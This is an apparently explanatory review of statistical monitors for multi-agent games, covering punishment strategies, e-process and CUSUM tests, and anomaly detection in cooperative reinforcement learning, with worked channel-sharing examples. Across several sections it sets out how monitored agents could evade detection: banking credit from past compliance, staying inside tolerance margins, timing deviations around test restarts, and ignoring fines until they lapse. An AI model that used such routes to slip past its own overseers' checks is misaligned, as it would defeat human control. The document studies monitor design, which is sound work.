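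On a scale where 1 is the best result under either standard, one such mismatched pair scored 0.12, while pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 or 0.95. Stastny and colleagues then modified amTFT to check whether the partner was following another acceptable standard before punishing it. If so, the agent could adopt that standard. When one member of the mismatched pair had this flexibility, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member it was. But a flexible agent accepts the terms of an inflexible partner, so tolerating honest disagreement also rewards agents that don't adapt.

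### Graded punishment and newer detectors

The original designs switch between full cooperation and full punishment. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises this as a poor response to a partner that cooperates partially, and proposes an agent that roughly matches its partner's degree of cooperation.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) vary the size of a fine. Their agent trains a network to predict which action by another agent would hurt it most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available actions. The fine rises with that probability. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the fine was 100% of the maximum for contributing nothing, 79% and 70% for two levels of partial contribution, and zero for contributing fully.

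The cut-off of 1/n is convenient but arbitrary. Probabilities add up to 1, so unless they are all equal, at least one action is above the cut-off, even when every action is harmless. The agents also need good predictions. In the Coin Game, their total reward was 24.6 with the trained network and 0.01 with a random one.

Tang and colleagues also address the cost of punishing a partner that does not respond. The agent compares the rate of defection across successive periods and punishes less often if its fines have not reduced it. A small tolerance ε keeps the agent from judging fines ineffective when defection is already rare. This adjustment made almost no difference among agents that respond to fines, but it saved the agent money against a partner that always defected. The adjustment also gives a strategic partner a reason to ignore fines at first, since the chance of being fined falls towards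 zero if fines appear to have no effect.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor to amTFT, a two-player method in which the agent never sees its partner's reward. The agent estimates its partner's interests by applying its own value function from the partner's position, which requires both players to have the same actions and similarly ordered payoffs. During play, it learns a cooperative policy that adds this estimate to its own value and a hostile policy that subtracts it.

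The agent switches between them using a CUSUM, a running total that cannot fall below zero. Engineers and statisticians have used such totals since the 1950s to detect changes quickly. When the total measures evidence of misconduct, the floor at zero prevents a partner from using a long record of good behaviour to offset later misconduct, as it can against CCC. Morri and colleagues report that a single such agent can induce cooperation in standard learners that would otherwise defect. L-TFT failed to do this with naive learners.

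## Hypothesis tests as triggers for punishment in repeated games

With L-TFT, the chance of punishing an honest partner was not known in advance. Capitaine and colleagues fix this chance first, then work out how quickly a test detects real deviations and how patient agents must be for the threat of punishment to deter them. Their paper contains no experiments or simulations, but its formulas are explicit enough to show what the approach would require of real agents.

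### The agreement

In the model, N agents repeat the same game indefinitely. Each has K actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agents agree on a protocol that sets the probabilities with which each will choose its actions, and after every round they all see which actions everyone took. They apply the same test to the same record, so they reach the same verdict at the same time. They follow the protocol until the test rejects the hypothesis of compliance for any agent, and then, as under a grim trigger, they all switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

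Unlike a market price, the record shows which agent took each action, so the test identifies a suspect. The sanction still applies to every agent, including those that passed the test.

The test has to meet two conditions:

- If every agent complies, the probability that punishment ever begins is at most γ.
- If an agent deviates by more than ε in total variation distance, punishment begins after a finite number of rounds on average.

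Deviations that shift at most ε of probability between actions can go unpunished. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so these deviations gain at most ε on average, even if the agent varies them from round to round.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets each round on what an agent will do, at odds that are fair if the agent follows the protocol. If the agent complies, no betting plan can raise the gambler's expected wealth. If the agent deviates, a gambler who works out how it deviates can become rich. The gambler's wealth thus measures the evidence against the agent, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) interprets e-processes in the same way. An e-process is a quantity, updated each round, that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the agent complies, no matter when the monitor decides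 to stop.

Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ if the agent complies. With γ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues. If the gambler stopped on reaching 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the expected final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which fair odds rule out.

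*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book by Ramdas and Wang, presents the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance. A monitor that checks after every round needs the limit to hold across all moments at once. *Betting on Bets* (2026) calls the probability of ever raising a false alarm the Ville error. For an ordinary test repeated indefinitely, that probability approaches 1.

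### The test on a shared channel

To apply this, Capitaine and colleagues need a betting plan that works without knowing how the agent might deviate. Theirs learns from the agent's past actions. Before each round, the monitor estimates the probability of every action a as

(number of times the agent has taken a + 1) / (number of rounds so far + K).

The added 1 and K keep the estimate above zero for actions the agent has not yet taken. After the round, the monitor divides the estimated probability of the agent's action by its prescribed probability and multiplies the wealth by this ratio. If the agent complies, each ratio has an expected value of 1, because the prescribed probabilities cancel and the estimates add up to 1. This holds only because the monitor makes its estimate before it sees the action.

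The table follows the shared-channel device, which should transmit with probability 0.2, through its first four slots.

| Slot | Action | Estimated probability | Prescribed probability | Ratio | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transmits | 1/2 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | Transmits | 2/3 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| 3 | Stays silent | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 2.60 |
| 4 | Transmits | 3/5 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 7.81 |

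The test rejects compliance when the wealth reaches N/γ. By Ville's inequality, each honest agent has at most a γ/N chance of ever triggering it, so the chance that at least one of N honest agents does is at most γ. If an agent takes an action that has probability zero under the protocol, the ratio is infinite and the test rejects immediately.

With two actions, the wealth after n slots with k transmissions simplifies to 1 / ((n + 1) × P), where P is the binomial probability that an honest device transmits exactly k times. With two devices and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 40. The overuse that triggers punishment is as follows.

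| Slots so far | Average for an honest device | Rejected at | Share of slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 249 | 24.9% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,165 | 21.7% |

The simple window monitor also needed a cut-off of 35 per 100 slots to keep an honest device's risk below 5% over 100 windows. This test keeps the combined risk for both devices below 5% however long it runs. It also accumulates evidence across windows. A device that transmits exactly 29 times in every 100 slots never crosses a cut-off of 30 per window, but this test rejects it by the end of the third window.

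The test itself has no tolerance margin; the margin ε appears only in the analysis of what agents can gain. A device that transmits with a constant probability of 0.21 will eventually fail the test, typically after tens of thousands of slots, because even a tiny average gain in the gambler's wealth compounds. An honest agent with a slightly miscalibrated random number generator would therefore face permanent punishment if the interaction lasted long enough.

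The test also triggers punishment when a device transmits too little, seven times or fewer in the first 100 slots, even though this leaves more of the channel to the other devices.

A monitor could allow a margin by testing whether the agent is within ε of the protocol instead of exactly on it. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Ville's inequality also covers hypotheses that include many probability distributions. One method is to divide by the highest probability that any permitted distribution gives the whole record. Capitaine and colleagues test only for exact compliance.

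### How long detection takes

The logarithm of the wealth is easier to follow than the wealth itself, because it adds up from round to round. For a device that transmits with probability 0.3, a gambler who knew this would gain on average

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.028

per slot. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another. The monitor has to learn the probability as it goes, which costs it about 2 in total over the first few hundred slots. It needs a logarithm of ln 40 ≈ 3.7 to reject, so detection takes roughly (3.7 + 2)/0.028, or about 200 slots.

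The detection delay depends on the threshold only through its logarithm, so a threshold that is stricter than necessary adds little delay. Reducing γ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the threshold by ten but adds only about 80 slots. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* shows that a monitor that commits to a fixed number of rounds can use a lower threshold, although it may no longer control false alarms if it continues past that point. Even halving the threshold would shorten the delay by only about 25 slots here.

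Capitaine and colleagues prove a general limit on the average delay for any constant deviation of at least ε:

10 ln(1/γ)/ε² + C(1 + |ln w|)/ε⁵,

where w is the smallest probability that the protocol gives to any action and C is a constant they do not specify. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 3,000 rounds. The second may be far larger, since 1/ε⁵ is 100,000. If C were 1 and w were 0.2, it would come to about 260,000 rounds.

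These figures are upper bounds, not measured delays. The device that transmits with probability 0.3 is at distance 0.1 from the protocol, so the bound covers it, yet the test needs only about 200 slots to detect it. The proof uses a threshold of 1/γ, although the test rejects at N/γ, and correcting this for two agents raises the first term to about 3,700. The paper also calls C universal, but a lemma used to derive it lets the constant depend on the number of actions and on the smallest probability.

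### How patient the agents must be

Let ū be an agent's best payoff, v its payoff from cooperation and u its payoff under punishment. A detection delay of τ rounds again replaces β with β^τ in the trigger condition. False alarms add a second change. They end cooperation with a probability of at most γ, so compliance is worth at least (1 − γ)v instead of v. Deviating doesn't pay if

β^τ ≥ (ū − (1 − γ)v) / (ū − u).

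The delay is random, but the condition depends only on its average. By this calculation, a deviator earns no more under an unpredictable delay than under a fixed delay of the same average length.

If the best payoff is 1, the cooperation payoff is 0.8, the punishment payoff is 0.3 and γ = 0.05, then the right side is (1 − 0.76)/0.7 ≈ 0.343. In the last column of the table, β is interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues for another round.

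| Average detection delay | Discount factor needed | Expected length of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection, no false alarms | 0.286 | 1.4 rounds |
| 200 rounds (as on the shared channel) | 0.9947 | 187 rounds |
| 3,000 rounds (first term of the bound) | 0.9996 | 2,800 rounds |
| 264,000 rounds (both terms, if C = 1) | 0.999996 | 247,000 rounds |

With these payoffs, the interaction has to last about as long as detection takes. Radio devices with 20-microsecond slots get through 2,800 rounds in less than a tenth of a second. In auditing, one of the paper's motivating examples, 2,800 rounds would take 700 years at one quarterly report per round, and even 187 rounds would take 47 years. Real auditors can detect manipulation sooner because they learn much more from each report than a single action reveals, but the guarantee as stated doesn't help them.

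The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes a deviator that earns the best possible payoff while being as hard to detect as one that barely deviates. A deviator at distance 0.1 gains at most 0.1 per round. Accounting for this lowers the requirement on the channel only from 0.9947 to about 0.993, so most of the patience required is due to the delay.

If the patience condition holds, the strategy is an (ε + γ)-equilibrium against constant deviations. An agent gains nothing from deviations larger than ε. It gains at most ε from smaller ones, and an agent that complies may lose up to γ through false alarms, so no agent can gain more than ε + γ by deviating.

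In the example, ε + γ is 0.15 and the temptation, from 0.8 to 1, is only 0.2, so the guarantee rules out little. Reducing ε and γ to 0.01 each would make the guarantee meaningful, but the first term of the delay bound would rise to about 460,000 rounds, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.999997.

The restriction to constant deviations matters more, because it limits the analysis to agents that choose one set of probabilities and keep to it until the test detects them. Capitaine and colleagues adopt it because no single test is powerful against every pattern of behaviour. For instance, if an agent complies at first and deviates later, its early compliance delays detection.

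### Testing in batches

The other version of the strategy divides the game into batches of L rounds. At the end of each batch, the agents compare how often each agent took each action with the prescribed probabilities. They add up the absolute differences for each agent and punish permanently if any agent's total is at least δ. This resembles a review strategy, except that nobody gets another chance after a failed review.

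For two actions, the total is twice the difference in either one. With δ = 0.1, a device on the shared channel passes if it transmits in more than 15% but less than 25% of the slots. The margin is explicit, and each batch is tested separately, so past compliance does not count toward later batches.

If everyone complies, the probability that at least one agent fails a batch is at most

2KN exp(−2Lδ²/K²).

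With K = N = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires batches of 1,337 rounds to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%. This holds for a batch that has not yet begun. For a batch already under way, the proof gives only half the exponent, which would double the length to about 2,674 rounds. Both figures are cautious. On the channel, the true chance of a false alarm in 1,337 slots is about 1 in 100,000, and a little over 500 slots would be enough to keep it below 1%.

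This version can handle any deviation because the other agents draw their actions independently in every round. An agent therefore cannot gain by choosing the right moment to transmit, and its expected payoff depends only on how often it takes each action. Discounting creates one exception, since an agent can take its most profitable actions early in a batch and make up for them later. Capitaine and colleagues show that an agent that passes a batch has gained at most

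δ + 3(1 − β^L)

per round, where the second term covers this reordering.

Under the two formulas, a larger δ reduces false alarms but allows a larger shift in behaviour. A larger L makes the frequencies more reliable but gives an agent more time before the next verdict. The table shows these trade-offs for two agents with two actions and β = 0.99999, with the false-alarm bound fixed at 1% per batch.

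| δ | Batch length L | Largest undetected gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 335 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1,337 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 5,348 | 0.21 |

Halving δ requires batches four times as long. When δ is below about 0.09, the extra room for reordering in these longer batches outweighs the benefit of the narrower margin. With β = 0.9999, the guarantee in the middle row would allow a gain of almost 0.48, so it is of little use unless the agents are very patient.

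### Ignoring histories that rarely happen

A Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its plan at the start of the game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires that no agent can gain by changing it later, whatever has happened so far. The batch strategy comes close to this stronger standard, but an unlucky streak can still give an honest agent a reason to deviate.

A device that randomizes its actions as the protocol requires may happen to transmit 300 times in the first 1,000 slots of a 1,337-slot batch. It will fail the batch if it reaches 335 transmissions. If it keeps following the protocol, it can expect to transmit another 67 times and will almost certainly be punished. To prevent this and preserve the agreement, it would have to break the protocol by staying silent.

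Capitaine and colleagues therefore define a weaker standard. In any given round, there must be a probability of at least 1 − q, for some small q, that the history is one in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. This is reasonable for a single round, but over a very long game the agents will probably reach some histories in which an agent can gain more than ε, and a designer should expect departures from the protocol there.

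The paper also shows how to choose δ and L so that both ε and q take a desired value. For two agents with two actions and a target of 0.1, it sets δ at 0.00625 and L at about 1.1 million rounds. The discount factor must then lie in a narrow range that corresponds to an expected interaction of about 180 to 360 million rounds, or one to two hours if each round takes a 20-microsecond slot.

The upper end of this range is surprising, because in folk theorems cooperation usually becomes easier to sustain as agents become more patient. Here, every batch carries some risk of a false alarm, so one is certain to occur eventually in an endless game. The resulting breakdown, even if it is far in the future, matters to patient agents much more than to impatient ones.

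If the true false-alarm rate were 1% per batch of 1,337 rounds, then with β = 0.99999 and the payoffs used above, agents that always comply would earn an average payoff of about 0.59 instead of 0.8. As β approaches 1, their average falls towards the punishment payoff of 0.3. More patient agents therefore need longer batches or a wider margin.

### What each version guarantees

Capitaine and colleagues present the choice as one between statistical and strategic guarantees.

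| | Test after every round | Test after every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that honest agents are ever punished | At most γ | 100%, though possibly very late |
| Deviations covered | Constant probabilities only | All |
| Type of equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximate subgame-perfect, except after rare histories |
| Evidence used | The whole record | The current batch |

In the batch version, punishment is certain to happen eventually, even if every agent is honest, whenever every agent's protocol is random and δ is not too large (below 0.5 if each agent mixes two actions). The proof uses an extreme case in which an honest agent happens to repeat its least likely action throughout a batch. This has a tiny but fixed probability in each batch, so it must eventually happen, and less extreme chance variation triggers the test long before then.

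Testing in batches is better than testing after every round when agents are software that searches for profitable deviations, because such software is unlikely to restrict itself to constant probabilities. If the main danger is a faulty or badly configured agent that behaves steadily, testing after every round fits better and protects honest agents for as long as the system runs.

Both versions assume that all agents see the same complete record. An agent whose log misses a few actions may start punishing while the others still cooperate, and its punishment will then look to them like a deviation. Capitaine and colleagues leave private signals, agents of different kinds and changing environments to future work. They also suggest that agents that observe payoffs could test directly whether someone has gained too much in a batch. Agents using such a test need not punish a device for transmitting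 too little.

### Permanent punishment after a false alarm

With γ = 0.05, up to 5% of groups whose members are all honest permanently stop cooperating. In the example, each member of such a group earns 0.3 instead of 0.8 in every remaining round. The average loss across all honest groups is small, at most 0.025 per member per round, because only the few groups that stop cooperating bear it. Capitaine and colleagues acknowledge that this uneven loss matters for fairness and for risk-averse agents, and they recommend the test after every round in such cases.

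The agents also have a reason to ignore a rejection. Large deviations do not benefit the agent that makes them, so a rejection is most likely a false alarm or the result of a deviation too small to matter. As in the Green–Porter cartel model, the threat works only if the agents cannot agree to call off the punishment.

Punishment may not need to be permanent. Suppose the agents punish for M rounds and then restart the test with a wealth of 1. A deviator gains at most 0.2 per round until the test detects it and loses 0.5 in each punished round. If agents hardly discount the future, a punishment 0.4 times as long as the detection delay cancels the gain, so a delay of 200 rounds requires 80 rounds of punishment. Honest agents face at most a 5% chance of a false alarm after each restart, so they face an average of at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, temporary wrongful punishments over the whole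 game. Capitaine and colleagues do not analyse this variant, and it would need its own proof, particularly against agents that time their deviations around the restarts.

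## Continuous monitoring for departures from equilibrium or from a set policy

Capitaine and colleagues test whether agents keep to agreed probabilities, but a monitor may not know those probabilities, or may care more about whether any agent has a reason to change what it does. Gauthier and colleagues offer two tests. One checks whether any agent has such a reason, using the payoffs and no agreed policy. The other checks whether agents follow a set policy, and it doesn't require the payoffs. Both tests rely on betting, as in the previous section, so a monitor can check the result after every round. Both assume that any deviation is present from the start.

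### Betting that an agent could have done better

Payoffs again lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the monitor calculates for every agent and every action a′ open to it

X = (payoff the agent received) − (payoff a′ would have given it),

with the other agents' actions unchanged. X is negative when a′ would have been better. A gambler who suspects that a′ is better in general starts with 1 unit of wealth and multiplies it by 1 − λX each round, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. In equilibrium, X averages zero or more for every a′, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. If a′ would gain the agent η per round on average, the expected factor is 1 + λη.

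The monitor runs one gambler for each action of each agent and raises an alarm when any of them reaches

(total number of actions, summed over agents) / α.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that any gambler ever gets there is at most α if the agents are in equilibrium.

The monitor works without information about which equilibrium the agents are playing, whereas an earlier test by Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2017) required that information and a data set of fixed size. However, the monitor does require the payoffs each agent would have earned from actions it never took. In a simple game, these payoffs can be read from the payoff table. Elsewhere, calculating them usually takes a model of the environment, and errors in the model become errors in X.

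### Why the best bet equals the edge

A large bet makes more money when the gambler is right about a round and loses more when it is wrong. The hardest case for a given η is one where X is always either −1 or 1, because the swings are then as large as possible. For the average gain to be η, the chance of −1 must be (1 + η)/2. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth then grows on average by

(1 + η)/2 × ln(1 + λ) + (1 − η)/2 × ln(1 − λ)

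per round. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = η. With η = 0.1, a bet of 0.1 yields growth of 0.0050 per round, and a bet of 0.05 yields 0.0038. A bet of 0.2 yields slightly less than nothing, so a gambler who bets twice the true edge no longer makes progress.

With the best bet, growth is about η²/2 per round, so halving η quadruples the time to detection. This is why η must be positive (see the opening section).

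In practice, the monitor rarely knows η, so Gauthier and colleagues spread the initial unit evenly over all bets between 0 and 1. The part of the money on badly chosen bets is soon lost, and the rest grows. They prove that the average delay is then at most

12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5] / η²,

where b is the alarm level. The term ln(4/η) is mostly the price of not knowing η. If the monitor does know it, the bound falls to 9 × [ln b + ln(1 + η)] / η².

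Here η describes how quickly the test detects a deviation and does not make the monitor ignore anything smaller. With money spread over all bets, even a tiny constant gain leads to an alarm eventually. For a real tolerance margin, the monitor can add ε to every X, which makes the gambler lose money unless the gain exceeds ε. (The bet must then be at most 1/(1 + ε), or the wealth could become negative.)

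### A game with two weak deviations

Gauthier and colleagues try the test on a game with two players and two actions each. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 plays first action | Player 2 plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays first action | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Player 1 plays second action | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

In the game's only equilibrium with random play, player 1 chooses its first action with probability 5/7 and player 2 with probability 5/11. The experiment instead sets these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.65. Each player could then gain about 0.033 per round by always playing its first action.

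There are four actions and α is 0.2, so the alarm level is 4/0.2 = 20. The general bound on the delay is then about 90,000 rounds, or about 25,000 if the monitor knows η. With the experiment's fixed bet of 0.05, the logarithm of each successful gambler's wealth grows by about 0.0016 per round, so the wealth reaches 20 after only roughly 1,900 rounds. The bound is much larger because it allows for payoffs that swing across their full range in every round, whereas in this game X = 0 and the gambler's wealth does not change when a player has already chosen its first action.

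Larger bets would have worked even better here. In a related scenario with η = 0.1, the growth rate rises with bet size up to the permitted maximum of 1, so λ = η is a safe choice but not always the fastest.

To check for false alarms, Gauthier and colleagues ran the equilibrium 300 times for 4,000 rounds. Three runs (1%) raised an alarm, compared with a permitted 20%. With a larger bet of 0.4, the rate was 15.3%. A monitor that makes small bets raises fewer false alarms than its limit permits, but takes longer to detect deviations.

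### Any false alarm, or a share of the alarms

The alarm level rises with the number of agents and actions because the monitor limits the chance that any gambler succeeds by luck. Gauthier and colleagues offer another rule for the less strict standard from the opening section, which limits only the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate). With m gamblers, the monitor flags k of them as soon as at least k have wealth of m/(kα) or more. In the game above, the monitor raises an alarm when one gambler reaches 20 or two reach 10.

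This rule never raises its first alarm later than the stricter one. In the two-player game, where both players' deviations produce evidence at about the same pace, it was 1.15 times as fast. The advantage grows with the number of gamblers. In a second experiment, where 20 agents played Rock-Paper-Scissors against one another, with 60 gamblers and an alarm level of 300, the rule reduced the average time to the first alarm from 2,025 rounds to 1,248.

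When the whole system is in equilibrium, keeping the expected share of false alarms below α is as strict as keeping the chance of any false alarm below α. Every alarm is then false, so the share is 100% whenever there is an alarm, and the expected share equals the chance of an alarm. The two rules differ only when some deviations are real, because the monitor's list may then include a few false alarms alongside the real ones. That is acceptable if the monitor uses the list to decide whom to investigate. If it excludes everyone on the list, α = 0.2 means that up to a fifth of the exclusions may be wrong on average.

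Testing fewer possibilities speeds up detection with a smaller trade-off. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment, Gauthier and colleagues used the first 50 rounds only to select the ten most promising of the 60 gamblers, then restarted those ten with an alarm level of 50. Detection took an average of 1,438 rounds under the strict rule and 802 under the false discovery rule. The error guarantees still hold because the test does not use the selection rounds. The risk is that a selection based on only 50 rounds leaves out a real deviation.

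### Comparing actions with a set policy

The second test asks whether an agent follows a specified policy. In each round, the monitor multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio

(probability of the action under a suspected deviation) / (probability of the action under the policy),

and raises an alarm at n/α, where n is the number of agents. This continues the work of Abraham Wald, who introduced the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester accepts the policy and stops. It needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. Gauthier and colleagues drop the lower limit, since a monitor that stopped after clearing an agent would miss everything the agent did later.

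They prove that the average delay is at most

(ln b + C) / KL,

where b is the alarm level, C is the largest possible change in the logarithm of the wealth in one round, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section.

Suppose ten devices share the channel from the earlier examples. Each should transmit with probability 0.2, but the monitor suspects that one transmits with probability 0.3. With α = 0.05, the alarm level is 200, and its logarithm is 5.30. C, the gain from one transmission, is ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and KL is 0.028 as before, so the delay is at most (5.30 + 0.41)/0.028, or about 202 slots. For two devices, the same formula gives about 145 slots, compared with roughly 200 for the test of Capitaine and colleagues, which has to estimate the device's transmission rate as it runs.

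A monitor loses this advantage if it tests for the wrong deviation. If the device transmits with probability 0.25, the gambler who bet on 0.3 gains so little that detection takes over 4,000 slots. Below about 0.248, the gambler loses money on average and the monitor cannot reliably detect the overuse. Choosing 0.3 therefore sets a tolerance margin of almost 0.05, even if the designer did not intend one. The test also does not detect devices that transmit too little, which the learning test would have punished.

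Gauthier and colleagues address this by dividing the initial unit among several suspected deviations. With five equally weighted candidates, the correct one starts with a fifth of the money and must grow five times as much. On the channel, this adds at most about 57 slots to the delay.

### Leaving an equilibrium and breaking an agreement

Tests for departures from equilibrium and from a set policy can give opposite results. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment, 15 agents followed the equilibrium strategy of choosing each action a third of the time, while five chose Rock 60% of the time. Paper does better than a uniform mix against opponents who overplay Rock, so the equilibrium test raised most of its alarms about the 15 agents that had not changed their behaviour.

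Gauthier and colleagues regard this as correct, and it is for their purpose, which was to determine whether any agent could gain by switching. A uniform agent could gain about 0.053 per round by always playing Paper, while a biased agent could gain only about 0.042 because it faces one fewer biased opponent. Yet a monitor that sanctioned the flagged agents would mostly punish agents that had kept to the agreement. The second test, given the uniform policy and the suspected bias, would detect each of the five biased agents within about 35 rounds on average.

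The first test can also miss a departure from the agreed policy. The two-player game above has equilibria without randomness, including one in which both players always choose their first action. If the players agreed on the random equilibrium and then both switched to this one, their average payoffs would rise from 0.52 and 0.41 to 0.9 and 0.5. Neither player could gain by deviating further, so the first test would never detect the switch.

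| Situation | Test for profitable alternatives | Test against the agreed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform players face opponents who overplay Rock | Flags mostly the uniform players | Flags the players who overplay Rock |
| Two players switch together to a better equilibrium | No alarm | Alarm within five rounds (α = 0.05, switch suspected) |
| Two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each fears retaliation | Flags both after 30 rounds (α = 0.05, λ = 0.4) | No alarm |

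The last row is the case from the opening section in which cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game but not of a single round. A group that relies on threats of punishment should not use the first test, because its members agree to forgo the gains that the test detects. The test suits systems in which the designer expects agents to settle into an equilibrium of each round and wants to know when they leave it.

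### Soccer and pursuit on a grid

In many environments, the right action depends on the situation. Checking for equilibrium there would require knowing how the whole future would have unfolded after each alternative action, which is rarely feasible. Gauthier and colleagues therefore check only for departures from the set policy in these environments, by comparing each action with what the policy prescribes in the current state.

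Their first experiment is a soccer game on a 5×4 grid, with an attacker and a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. They computed an equilibrium policy and mixed in a small amount of random play, so that every action had a probability of at least 1% and no single action could end the test at once. The deviating attacker follows, with weight ε, a version of the policy that moves towards the goal only a tenth as often and retreats or waits instead.

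Over 150 runs at each of five values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5, the detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², so a deviation a tenth as large took about 100 times as long to detect. This is because a small deviation makes some actions slightly more likely and others slightly less, and the resulting gains and losses in wealth almost cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to ε². On the channel, the limit on the delay likewise rises from 202 slots to about 17,000 when a device transmits with probability 0.21 instead of 0.3. Gauthier and colleagues fitted their theoretical curve to the result at ε = 0.5, so the experiment supports the rate of growth but does not test the accuracy of the bound.

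In the second experiment, the monitor is not given ε. Three predators pursue one prey on a 10×10 grid. The set policy is to move at random, but one predator secretly mixes in moves that bring it closer to the prey. The monitor splits its betting money among five candidate values of ε: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Detection times again followed 1/ε² for true values between 0.05 and 0.8. A true value of 0.05 is about the smallest these candidates can detect, because a bet on 0.1 then roughly breaks even.

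In one published run with ε = 0.6, the wealth passed the alarm level of 20 after eight moves, reaching 30. The predator then moved away from the prey, and the wealth dropped to 8. The guarantee against false alarms applies to the first crossing, so checking the wealth only occasionally would preserve it but could miss such a brief peak.

The formula for the delay is less well supported in these games than on the channel. Its proof assumes that the current state is independent of the previous one, which is rarely true when agents move one square at a time. If an agent can spend long periods in states that reveal little about its policy, the limit needs an additional constant.

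### Credit from past compliance

An agent that complies at first and deviates later is a problem for both tests. While a device transmits at the agreed rate of 0.2, the gambler who bet on 0.3 loses money, and the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0257 per slot on average, or about 26 over 1,000 slots. If the device then starts transmitting with probability 0.3, the gambler needs about 900 slots to get back to 1 unit and almost 200 more to reach the alarm level.

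In effect, each compliant slot allows the device 0.9 slots of undetected overuse. After 10,000 compliant slots, it could overuse the channel for about 9,000 more before the evidence even returned to its starting point. A strategic agent could exploit this, and an agent that drifts after a software update would benefit without intending to.

The learning test of Capitaine and colleagues is less affected, because its estimate follows the device's actual behaviour, so the test loses little money while the device complies. But the estimate pools old and new slots, so the test detects the change slowly. With ten devices, it would take about 700 slots to detect the deviation after 1,000 compliant slots, compared with about 260 from a fresh start.

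### Resetting the evidence

A CUSUM, the running total with a floor at zero that Morri and colleagues' agent uses, removes the credit. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. For the likelihood-ratio test, the total is

W = max(0, previous W + ln(likelihood ratio)).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. On the channel, W stays near zero for as long as the device complies. If h = ln 200, the average delay after a change is at most about 202 slots, the same as for a deviation that begins in the first slot. Detecting a change with as little delay as possible is called quickest detection.

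Returning to zero weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Each return starts a new test, so a false alarm is certain to occur eventually, as with the batches of Capitaine and colleagues. The designer can no longer limit the chance of ever raising one and has to choose an average time between false alarms instead.

If the device complies, the CUSUM takes at least 200 slots on average to raise a false alarm. To see why, imagine that a new gambler with 1 unit joins the betting in every slot. The gamblers' combined wealth is then expected to grow by exactly the 1 unit per slot that newcomers bring. One gambler has at least 200 units when the alarm is raised, so newcomers must have brought in at least 200 units on average by then.

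For this device, the actual time between false alarms is much longer, roughly 10,000 slots. But ten honest devices would together trigger a false alarm about every 1,000 slots, or every 20 milliseconds at the slot length used earlier. Raising the threshold h to 9.9 would increase the time between false alarms to about a million slots per device, while the limit on the delay would rise only from 202 slots to 366.

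Sanctions also have to be temporary. If a sanction lasts 1,000 slots and the monitor then restarts, an honest device spends about 9% of its time under sanction at the lower threshold and 0.1% at the higher one.

| | Likelihood-ratio test without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for an honest agent | Limited chance of a false alarm, ever | Limited frequency of false alarms |
| Delay if the deviation starts in the first slot | At most 202 slots | At most 202 slots |
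| Delay after 1,000 compliant slots | About 1,100 slots | At most 202 slots |
| Suitable sanction | Can be permanent | Temporary |

### Teammates that learn what to expect

All of these calculations require the agreed probabilities. When a team of agents has learned to cooperate by trial and error, nobody has written those probabilities down. An agent may also see only part of what its teammate sees, so it could not work out what to expect even with a complete copy of the teammate's policy. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 conference paper by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, replaces the agreed probabilities with learned predictions. After the team is trained, each agent uses 20,000 further episodes to train a neural network that predicts each teammate's next action from the agent's own observations.

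The agent then gives the teammate's action a normality score,

ln(predicted probability of the action / predicted probability of the likeliest action),

and raises an alarm if the average score falls below a threshold. If the prediction for three actions is 70%, 20% and 10%, the likeliest action scores 0 and the second scores −1.25. When the network has no idea what to expect, all actions score about 0, so the monitor does not hold its own uncertainty against the teammate.

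In Kazari and colleagues' experiments, the attacks take control of one agent's actions or tamper with its observations. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

| Task | Control of actions | Tampering with observations |
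|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, 5 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft battle, 10 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
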